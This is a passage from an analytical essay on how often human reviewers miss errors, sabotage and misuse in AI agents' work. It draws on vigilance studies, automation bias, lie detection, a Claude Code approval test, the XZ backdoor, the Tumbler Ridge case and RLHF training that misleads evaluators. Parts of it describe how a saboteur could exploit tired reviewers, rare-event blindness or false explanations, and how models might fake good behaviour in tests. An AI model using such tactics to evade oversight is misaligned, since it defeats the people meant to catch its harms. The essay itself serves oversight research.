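The simulation's assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed looks the hardest to defend. If safeguards deter people, a sudden public failure could also attract them. In the example above, losing the safeguards would raise expected successes from 1.6 to 4.8 if there were still 100 attempts a year, and to 9.6 if the news doubled the number of attempts. A cautious developer could allow for this by entering a higher number of attempts, but it would have to guess how high.

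The safety case also relies on the assistant behaving the same way in tests as it does with the public. Clymer and colleagues support this partly by judging that language models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. They wrote that in May 2025, and a developer would need to check it again for each more capable model. An argument about human misuse can therefore fail because the AI system fakes good behaviour in tests.

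Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but still think it is more useful than no model. That seems right as long as nobody treats the result as a measurement. The red team's times were measured, but experts estimated the number of attempts and people's persistence. Clymer and colleagues also warn that too much caution would "cry wolf" and burden developers for no good reason.

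Companies could use the same approach for human reviewers. As well as reporting that reviewers caught 70% of planted changes, a company could record how many hours a skilled tester needed to get one past them, and whether the next one took less time. If the first took three weeks and the fourth took an afternoon, the tester would have found a weak spot that the average detection rate would not show.

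### Acts that are neither accidents nor sabotage

A person can deliberately exploit someone else's honest mistake. Suppose the agent is missing a document and so deletes the permission check, and the engineer approves the change. Six months later, the colleague discovers that he can export the customer file and does so. The accidental deletion is what Kelly and Boring call a latent error, meaning one that sits unnoticed in a system long before an accident. The colleague's deliberate theft of the file is the misuse that turns it into harm.

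An analyst who considers only accidents will underestimate this risk. Suppose the agent introduces 100 accidental flaws in a year and reviewers miss 23. If each missed flaw has a 1% chance of causing serious harm by accident, there is about a 21% chance that at least one will. If an intruder goes looking for flaws and has a 10% chance of being able to use each one, there is about a 91% chance that he will find at least one he can use. Reliability analysis can estimate how many flaws remain in the code, but the analyst needs an adversary model to estimate what somebody could do with them. If separate teams cover malice and mistakes, as RobotCorp's plan would allow, they need to agree on which team counts these flaws.

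People also break rules knowingly without wanting to cause harm. An engineer might switch off a slow security test to meet a deadline and tell herself she will run it on Monday. One definition of human error in Kelly and Boring's course includes "intentional action or circumvention", and some reliability methods have a category for deliberate violations. That category is mostly meant for crews that believe another action would be better than the written procedure. The engineer is unlikely to search for whatever her reviewer is worst at catching, but she may still avoid mentioning what she did.

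In other cases, people know about the problem but don't stop it. An article reproduced in the course describes how engineering managers at NASA and its contractor Thiokol came to accept damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The seals showed signs of failure after three of the five flights in 1984 and eight of the nine in 1985. They later played a major role in the Challenger accident. The managers didn't want an accident, but they chose to keep flying. A higher detection rate would not have helped, because people had already found the damage.

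The same three kinds of flaw show how quickly an agent could learn what reviewers miss without anybody intending it, as Mitchell and colleagues fear. Suppose a developer trains an agent on the changes reviewers approved, and its remaining flaws then occur in the same proportions as the flaws reviewers missed. Reviewers miss 23% of the flaws in the original mix. Interaction flaws are only 10% of that mix but 35% of the flaws they miss, so reviewers miss 42% of the next version's flaws. After another round they miss 62%, and after a third, 73%. The share keeps rising towards the 80% that a saboteur with perfect knowledge would achieve.

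An agent trained on its reviewers' approvals would probably introduce fewer flaws overall, but a growing share of them would be flaws the reviewers are bad at catching. This would happen even if the agent had no forbidden aim and knew nothing about the reviewers. The company therefore can't keep using the miss rate it measured on earlier accidents, even if it is sure the agent isn't scheming.

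## How often reviewers miss errors that nobody intended

A company can't assume its reviewers would catch sabotage as often as they catch honest mistakes, but their record with honest mistakes is a sensible place to start. Reviewers who miss a mistake in plain view will probably do no better once somebody has disguised it. Psychologists have measured such misses since the 1940s, and the rate varies widely. People missed 7% of targets under one set of conditions and 86% under another. The rate depends a lot on how long people have been checking, how rarely they find anything, whose work they think they are checking and how much of it there is.

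### Attention fades during a long watch

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he recreated the airmen's working conditions in a laboratory. In his Clock Test, participants watched a pointer move around a blank white face, one step every second, and reported the rare occasions when it skipped a step.

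Participants caught about 10% fewer skips after half an hour, and slowly got worse over the rest of a two-hour watch. According to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a half-hour break fully restored their performance, but warning them to be on high alert at a particular time made no difference.

Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and still disagree about what causes it. In signal detection terms, the observer might become worse at telling signals from everything else, or she might raise her threshold and report only what she is sure of. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, discuss a third possibility, that she sometimes stops looking. They describe a 1960s experiment in which people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. As the session went on, people tended to report fewer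 of the larger discs and raise fewer false alarms, while their d', a measure of how well they could tell signals from everything else, stayed the same. But d' did fall in experiments with a continuously moving clock hand.

If reviewers miss more errors as the day goes on because their threshold for flagging them has risen, they will also raise fewer false alarms, and their manager could mistake this for an improvement.

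The Clock Test is a reasonable model of someone watching an agent's actions scroll past, because participants had about a second to notice a skipped step. It resembles code review less, because an engineer can reread a line if something prompts her to.

### People miss more when problems are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that an image didn't contain one. Later research suggests that people who rarely find anything both stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a target.

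Some of these misses may come from answering too quickly rather than failing to see. People in a similar search could catch their own mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last answer. But researchers have also reported the rarity effect in airport security searches and medical screening.

The effect may be much larger for extremely rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used millions of searches to study it. The searchers were playing a game in which they looked for 78 illegal items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players weren't professional screeners, and they had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so rarity alone may not explain the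 difference.

Each kind of problem needs its own base rate. Mitroff and Biggs note that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one sign of it. Similarly, an engineer who finds clumsy error handling every week may keep finding it but miss a deleted permission check because she has never seen one.

A seeded test with too many planted examples can make reviewers look much better than they are. If reviewers behaved like Wolfe's participants, their miss rate would be more than four times as high in work where one change in 100 is harmful as in a test where half are.

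### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias can make a reviewer follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system hasn't flagged it. To separate this bias from ordinary carelessness, researchers have to show people the same error and change only who seems to have made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

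Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist of which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. They also varied the student's work so that the fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, which made the suggested mark always wrong by three points. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was above or below the fair one.

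| Suggested mark | Supposed grader | Average distance from the fair mark after review | Reduction in the original three-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | Colleague | 1.38 | 54% |
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | AI system | 1.58 | 47% |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | Colleague | 1.93 | 36% |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | AI system | 1.81 | 40% |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI system. The raw averages differ by about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, they found no significant difference, but their estimate was imprecise and is compatible with the AI label making teachers' marks up to 0.6 points more accurate or 0.4 points less accurate.

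Review helped in this experiment, since every mark would have been three points wrong without it. However, the teachers left at least around half of the error in place, even though the checklist practically gave them the answer. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because each teacher had only one suggested mark to check.

Most of the remaining error also had little to do with AI. Teachers were still 1.4 points off on average when they thought a colleague had marked too harshly, and the AI label added only 0.3 points. They seem to have anchored on the suggested mark, whoever it came from. A company that eliminated automation bias might therefore still have reviewers who correct too little.

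Goulas and colleagues think the teachers took harshness as a sign that the AI system was competent. "When it’s being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because teachers rated the grader only after giving their own marks, and on average they rated human graders as more able than AI systems in both scenarios.

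The AI label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or described themselves as good with technology. It had no significant effect among those who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, taught science or mathematics, or were less confident with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but a company shouldn't assume that its most technically confident staff will be the hardest to mislead.

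### Doctors can trust AI too little as well as too much

Reviewers also make avoidable mistakes when they ignore good advice from an AI system. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that showing AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. If a radiologist and an AI system both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is largely one piece of evidence, but the radiologist may count it as two.

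The radiologists did perform better when they were given contextual information that the AI system lacked. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct their mistakes in using AI predictions, it is usually better to give a case to a person alone or to AI alone than to a person assisted by AI. Their result suggests that a reviewer is most useful when she has information the system lacks, like the billing manager who knows that only three people ever run the customer export.

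Doctors can also overlook an AI system's mistakes even when they have the evidence to recognise them. Digital Health Insights reports on experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment as with it, but the doctors didn't recognise that it was useless. They appeared no better at identifying the AI errors than lay people in an earlier study.

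Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed, and cite cases in which operators did catch errors by automated systems. They also point out that people sometimes override a system when it is right. A company that simply told its reviewers to trust AI less could therefore replace some of their misses with false alarms.

### When there is too much to review

Volume limits how much a reviewer can catch even if she never gets tired and trusts nobody. Suppose an engineer can carefully read 300 lines of code an hour, has two hours a day for reviews, and catches 80% of the harmful flaws in the code she reads. An agent submits changes of 400 lines each, with flaws spread evenly through them.

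| Changes per day | Hours needed to read them all | Share she can read | Harmful flaws she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 30% | 24% |
| 10 | 13.3 | 15% | 12% |
| 50 | 66.7 | 3% | 2.4% |

The engineer is equally skilled in every row. If the company tested her on one change a day, it would correctly measure an 80% detection rate, but that figure would be badly wrong once the agent submitted ten a day.

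The reviewer can catch more flaws by choosing what to read. If half the flaws were in the riskiest 15% of the code and she could recognise that part, she would catch 40% of all flaws at ten changes a day. If she skimmed everything instead, she would have only 1.8 seconds per line, and her 80% detection rate would no longer apply.

More output can also make each flaw harder to notice. Suppose an agent improves from one harmful flaw in every 50 changes to one in every 500, and the company responds by giving it ten times as much work. The agent produces as many harmful flaws as before, but the engineer reviewing its work has to find them among ten times as many changes. She may also stop expecting flaws because so few changes contain one.

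### What approval rates say about reviewers

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A developer can face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. Reviewing 200 requests would take an hour and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each, or about 17 minutes at five seconds each.

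Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, but that rate alone doesn't show how carefully they review them. Anthropic thinks many users click through by reflex, though careful users would also approve most requests if most were safe. Suppose two requests in every 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests, which is more than Claude Code users do. Someone who approves 97% rejects 30 requests in every 1,000, and those 30 could include both of the dangerous ones or neither.

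Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and suggests that they scrutinise plans more closely than individual commands. That may be true, but people also reject safe plans because they want something different, and they are less likely to have strong preferences about a command that lists the files in a folder.

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

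Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. This looks like fading attention, although people also come to expect a harmless request after seeing fifty of them. The testers who saw the most requests may also have clicked through them fastest.

The testers seem to have been poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, not just reluctant to reject requests. If they rejected 3% of harmless requests, as ordinary users do with requests overall, their sensitivity (d') would be only about 0.8. This figure is rough because it combines data from two groups of people.

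Anthropic published the results when it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers were also not risking their own code, which may have made them less careful than usual. On the other hand, they knew somebody was evaluating them, and the planted command was meant to be obvious.

The automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116, so adding their decisions to the automated check would have raised the detection rate to 89.6%. At their overall detection rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16.

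In addition to the low detection rate, many users let commands run without reviewing them. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let at least some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A test that counts only the requests people see would leave out these commands.

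Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval therefore lets some serious harm through, but 6.3% isn't a miss rate because it excludes harmful actions that users stopped and sessions that the systems didn't flag.

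### Which results apply to deliberate acts

A tired engineer is likely to miss a deleted permission check whether the agent removed it by mistake or on purpose. But a saboteur can choose a time when the reviewer is likely to be tired, such as a Friday evening. In Anthropic's test, a dangerous command had about an 83% chance of approval early in a session and about a 95% chance after 50 requests. The overall figure of 86% would therefore underestimate the risk from a saboteur who waits.

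Deliberate acts are probably even harder to notice than accidents because they are rarer. An engineer may find ordinary bugs every day but work for years without seeing sabotage. Finding bugs might keep her attentive, but it wouldn't necessarily make her suspect that someone had planted one.

Automation bias could also help a deliberate act succeed, especially if the reviewer relies on an explanation that comes with the work. The Greek teachers had a truthful checklist, but a grader who wanted a student to fail could mark correct answers as wrong until the checklist supported the low mark. A teacher who relied on that checklist, however closely she compared it with the mark, would see no reason to change the mark. To catch this, she would have to read the student's answers and judge them herself.

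An agent that has deleted a permission check might tell the engineer that another service now performs it. To check this, she has to read the other service's code, which takes time she needed to review the rest of the day's changes.

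## How often people miss deliberate deception and misuse by other people

An engineer who has no time to check an explanation has to decide whether to believe it. Psychologists have tested many times how well people can distinguish lies from truths, and most people do only slightly better than chance. People catch more deception when they can collect evidence, but someone first has to suspect deception.

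### Telling lies from the truth

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute, usually from a recording with sound. They had no training, no lie detector and no way to check the facts. They knew that some speakers were lying, and in about nine groups out of ten exactly half the statements were lies. A miss was a lie that someone judged to be true.

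When people judged whether speakers were lying, they were right about 54% of the time. They recognised 48% of the lies and mistook 39% of the truths for lies. Their average sensitivity (d') was only 0.24, compared with roughly 0.8 for the testers Anthropic showed dangerous commands to.

Bond and DePaulo argue that people's ability to tell lies from truth is weak but real, and larger than most effects social psychologists study. It would still be of little use to a reviewer, because lies are much rarer at work than in these experiments. The table shows what would happen if people at work also caught 48% of lies and accused 39% of honest speakers.

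| Share of statements that are lies | Share of all judgements that are right | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 55% |
| 10% | 60% | 12% |
| 1% | 61% | 1.2% |

Overall accuracy rises only because there are more truths to recognise. People would probably also miss more of the lies if lies were rare, as they do with other rare targets. Researchers are still working out how the usual even mix of truths and lies affected the results, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data partly for this reason.

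Being more suspicious does not solve the problem, because in studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to accuse more honest speakers. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed much more in how readily people made accusations than in how well they could tell lies from truths.

A reviewer who reads an AI agent's written explanation may not lose much by not seeing a face. When people judged whether a speaker was lying, those who watched silent video were right only about half the time, while those who could also hear the speaker were right 54% of the time. People who read transcripts did better than those who watched silent video and about as well as those who could hear the speaker.

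Speakers who badly wanted people to believe them looked less honest on video than speakers with nothing at stake. Bond and DePaulo suspect that observers mistake nervousness for a guilty conscience. If so, an honest engineer worried about his job might attract more suspicion than a relaxed thief. Preparation helped liars a little in experiments that tested it directly, and a colleague who wants to sell customer records has weeks to prepare his story.

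Experience doesn't seem to help much. In an experiment by Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), experienced detectives were no more accurate than students, but were more confident and more likely to accuse innocent people. Bond and DePaulo later analysed individual scores and found little difference between judges (described in Science News' *Lie defectives*). The best judge was right about 75% of the time, no better than the luckiest guesser would have done.

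*A Few Can Catch a Liar* provides some contrary evidence. It reports high accuracy in two law-enforcement groups and a selected group of clinical psychologists, who watched videos of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions. Some specialists may therefore be good at this kind of task. But a company would have to test its own reviewers to find out whether any of them are, and a reviewer who can tell when people lie about their opinions might not recognise a false account of what a piece of code does.

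### How lies come to light outside the laboratory

The most important criticism of these experiments is that people seldom catch real lies by watching the liar. Sanchez describes a study by Park and colleagues (2002), who asked college students how they had discovered a lie they remembered. The students had discovered most of the lies through other people, physical evidence, a conflict with something they already knew, or a confession.

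Levine (2014) argues that people miss deception because they believe statements by default, usually without considering whether they are lies, and need some evidence before they reject them. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) add that accusing somebody too early can damage the accuser's reputation, so it makes sense to wait for proof.

Park and colleagues' study can't show how often people catch real lies, because the students could recall only the lies they had discovered. If each student had caught one lie and believed 50 others, the results would look the same. The study does suggest that the 54% figure shouldn't be applied to a reviewer who can investigate. Bond and DePaulo excluded people who already knew each other or had aids to lie detection, and in most workplaces people at least know each other.

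In the experiments, people who had seen a speaker before were somewhat better at telling that speaker's lies from truths (56% correct, compared with 52%), but they also seemed more inclined to believe the speaker. The engineer may know that her colleague doesn't usually work on the export code, which is useful evidence, but she may also like him and give him the benefit of the doubt.

Evidence found afterwards can also come too late to prevent the harm. If the engineer approves the deletion of the permission check, a log of unusual exports might expose the colleague a week later, after the customer file has been taken.

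### AI-written exam answers

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes what was in effect a seeded test of exam markers at the University of Reading. In the summer of 2023, researchers at the university created accounts for 33 fictitious students and submitted 63 exam scripts written entirely by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The scripts were for take-home exams in five psychology modules and made up about 5% of the submissions.

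The markers knew nothing about the test and, because marking was anonymous, could not have noticed an unfamiliar name. But the university had told them to look for signs of cheating: answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material from outside the course, or cited sources that did not support the claims. Almost all of those who attended the debriefing said they had been aware of the threat from AI.

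Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts, or 6%. Scarfe and colleagues counted a script as detected if a marker reported any concern about poor academic practice, even without mentioning AI. Only two of the four reports mentioned it. With so few scripts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%, but even 15% is poor.

The AI scripts also earned grades about half a grade boundary higher on average than those of real students, which helped them avoid a second check. A moderator read a random selection of scripts, plus any that had failed or that the first marker had flagged, so a good script that raised no concern would reach the moderator only by chance. Many companies choose work for a second review in a similar way, and a saboteur whose code passes its tests would benefit just as much.

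Markers caught four of the 46 GPT-4 scripts from short-answer exams and none of the 17 essays. The system used for essays compared each one with a large database of existing text, but that comparison is meant to find copying, and GPT-4 had written new text.

Scarfe and colleagues think their result probably overstates how often markers catch real cheats, because they submitted GPT-4's answers almost unchanged, and a student worried about being caught would edit them. In safety-case terms, their adversary model was a student who made little effort and didn't know what markers look for.

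The study can't provide a false-alarm rate, because nobody could say for certain whether a marker who flagged a real student's script was right. Real students had access to the same AI systems, and Scarfe and colleagues think many of them used AI. The true share of AI-written scripts was therefore at least 5% and possibly much higher. If it was much higher, the planted scripts may have been hard to spot partly because they resembled so many others.

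The markers' main job was to grade, which may explain some of the misses. But people also struggle when spotting the AI is their only task. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), participants exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time and had to say which was the person. Participants did no better than guessing against three AI systems that had been given suitable instructions, which fooled them at least half the time. The conversations were short, and participants might have done better in longer ones.

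Detection software has not reliably solved the problem either. Scarfe and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew a detection tool that recognised only 26% of AI-written text. Turnitin, which sells software for submitting and grading student work, first claimed that its detector caught 97% with very few false alarms, but later acknowledged that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory. A company that buys a tool to help its reviewers should expect a similar gap between claimed and real performance until it has tested the tool on its own work.

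Markers might be much better at recognising a forged document or sabotage than at recognising GPT-4's prose. The exam study is still relevant because it shows that experienced staff who knew about a form of cheating and had a list of warning signs could miss nearly all of it while doing their normal work.

Organisations rarely publish tests like this one. The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, for example, sends undercover staff through airport checkpoints with prohibited items but keeps the detection rates classified. Results leaked to the press suggested that screeners had missed most of the items. Without an official account of what the testers carried and how well they hid it, outsiders can't tell whether the screeners were careless or the testers were unusually skilled.

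### The XZ Utils backdoor

In 2024, a person whom other developers trusted nearly caused a serious disaster for the software industry. A single volunteer had for years maintained XZ Utils, a free set of data compression tools included in most Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about two years contributing useful work, while other accounts complained that the volunteer was too slow and needed help. Jia Tan eventually became a co-maintainer with the power to publish new versions, and released two that contained a hidden backdoor. On affected machines, the backdoor could have let an intruder run commands without a password.

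Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first affected release. He was measuring a database's performance, not looking for sabotage, when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. Most widely used versions of Linux had not yet adopted the affected releases.

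Defenders of ordinary oversight can fairly count Freund's discovery as a success. Anybody could examine the software, and Freund, a curious person outside the project, stopped an attack that had taken years to prepare. He also knew how long a login should take, and that kind of background knowledge helps colleagues notice when something is wrong.

The project's review failed because the attacker had become one of the reviewers and could approve their own changes. The backdoor also happened to slow down logins enough for one person, Freund, to notice. A more careful attacker might have avoided the delay, and Freund would then have had no reason to look.

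### What AI companies can see of misuse

Companies that run AI services have to find misuse among the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so they use software for most of the search. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how it sends some automatically flagged cases to human reviewers, because software can detect a sign of trouble without identifying the user's intent. The reviewer may conclude that the user broke the rules or might commit violence, call for a closer look, or dismiss the case. Reviewers judge only the cases that software has selected, so if it misses 40% of harmful users, even perfect reviewers can't catch more than 60%.

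Reviewers may also see only a small part of what a person is doing. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), OpenAI's February 2026 threat report described banned accounts linked to romance scams, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement. Some users posed as law firms, a dating agency or US officials, and combined ChatGPT with social media accounts and other tools. A request for a letter from a law firm looks normal unless the reviewer knows that the firm doesn't exist, and the evidence for that is probably on another company's website.

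These published cases show what people try to do and what companies can recognise, but they are a poor guide to how well detection works. A company can describe only the accounts it found, and it has good reason not to explain exactly how it found them. It may also not know when a scam began, and therefore how long it took to notice.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI noticed a dangerous user but did not prevent her from killing people. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged her messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do.

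OpenAI closed the account that month but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school.

CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reported OpenAI's first public explanation, which was that the account had not met its threshold for contacting the police, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said it tried not to report people too readily because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reports raise privacy concerns.

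The concern about reporting too many users is reasonable. Many people write about violence because they are angry, unwell or working on a novel. If one in every 1,000 users whom reviewers considered reporting went on to attack somebody, reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who would not have attacked anyone for each one who would. Some of those visits might do serious harm. But missing an attacker can lead to eight deaths, and the police may have information about a person that OpenAI lacks.

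British Columbia gives a different account of the decision in its lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the complaint alleges that the reviewers concluded the user posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, and that OpenAI's leadership declined. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the reviewers detected the danger and interpreted it correctly but lacked the power to act on it, much as alerts at Société Générale reached people who did not stop the trading. If OpenAI's account is complete, the reviewers detected the messages but did not find enough in them to predict an attack. A higher detection rate would not have changed the decision under either account.

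In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed that the user had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for finding people who return after a ban, but it missed her, and the company discovered the account only after her name became public. Closing the first account therefore did not keep her off ChatGPT. It also ended OpenAI's view of what she wrote there, without alerting anybody who could look into her life outside ChatGPT.

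CityNews reports that the gaming platform Roblox had also banned her, and that she had posted elsewhere about psychotic episodes and an interest in mass shooters. Nobody in these reports appears to have connected all of these signs.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June account under its current rules. In the several months before, the company had made its criteria more flexible to account for users who never mention a target, a method or a date. It had also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. Yet OpenAI contacted the police about this user only after the shooting, so it apparently did not revisit the June decision when it changed the rules. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the minister asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.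 Altman apologised to the town in April.

The new criteria may well be better, but the fact that they would catch this case is weak evidence of that, because people who know how a case ended can always find a rule that would have caught it. To learn whether the criteria work, OpenAI would need to have reviewers who don't know the outcomes apply them to a mixture of old cases, and also count how many harmless users the reviewers would report.

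Outsiders may soon be able to judge the evidence the reviewers had. McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a US court to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games. On 3 December, a judge ordered the company to make the conversations public with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Readers will already know about the shooting, so the warnings will probably look clearer to them than they did to OpenAI's staff in June 2025.

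### Why nobody knows how much misuse companies miss

An AI company can't count the misuse it missed, so the number of cases it caught doesn't show what share it caught. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page states that the company made 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. If each report concerned one case, catching 95% of about 133,000 cases or 10% of about 1.27 million would produce the same total.

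A rise in the number of reports is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that OpenAI's detection improved, that more people misused the service, or that the company lowered its reporting threshold and made more false reports. The number of banned accounts doesn't show how many people stopped misusing the service, because a banned person can open another account. The Tumbler Ridge user did this, but a count of bans would still record that case as a success.

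A company can roughly estimate how much misuse it misses if it has a second, independent way of finding misuse. Suppose its own systems have found 400 scam accounts, and banks separately report 50 accounts that their customers complained about. If the company had already found 20 of those 50, its systems seem to catch about 40% of scam accounts, and there are probably about 1,000 in total. With only 50 accounts to compare, the true rate could easily be between 26% and 55%.

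The estimate is also wrong if both methods find the same kind of scammer. Banks mostly hear about scams that their victims recognised, and the company's software may be good at catching those too. The quiet, competent scammers would then be missing from both lists, and the company would think it was catching 40% when the true figure was lower. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate an animal population by trapping it twice, because some animals avoid every trap, and people who misuse an AI service have a stronger reason than animals to avoid detection.

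The misses that become public are usually those that end badly. OpenAI learned about the second Tumbler Ridge account because its owner's name was in the news. If she had given up her plans, the account might still be open, and no record of the company's misses would include it.

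## How often people have noticed deliberately unsafe behaviour by AI systems

Researchers can measure how often people notice unsafe behaviour by making an AI system misbehave, but they have seldom done so. The evidence comes from four controlled studies, and none of them measured how often ordinary reviewers, doing their normal work, notice an AI system hiding a deliberate act. Companies have also published accounts of what their AI agents did in 2026. These accounts are more realistic than the studies, but they cover only the acts that somebody eventually discovered, so they can't show how many were missed.

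### Training on human approval

Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the first model towards answers the reward model scores highly. The scores reflect what looks right to people, so a model could learn to make its wrong answers more convincing.

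Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training with human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. They showed people answers that two small language models gave before and after this training. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. The model had picked one and argued for it. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Participants in both tasks earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

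Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once on judgements of similar answers and once on general preferences from a public website. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs that way.

| Task and type of training | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training | People's overall error rate, before training | After training |
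|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the increase. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch because the arguments were more consistent and the faulty programs passed the evaluators' tests more often.

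A later attempt to replicate part of this result failed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the reading passages very short. In about 86–88% of the examples, the model didn't receive enough of the passage to work out the right answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. A model trained under those conditions can still learn to sound convincing, even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

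Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, restored the passages and made some smaller changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gaining reward while getting worse at the task. However, they reran only the reading task with general preferences, and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The problem also disappeared with the newer model and the shortened passages, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation. The original paper doesn't mention that the passage was withheld from the reward model, but its first author told them this was a choice based on earlier research with human judges.

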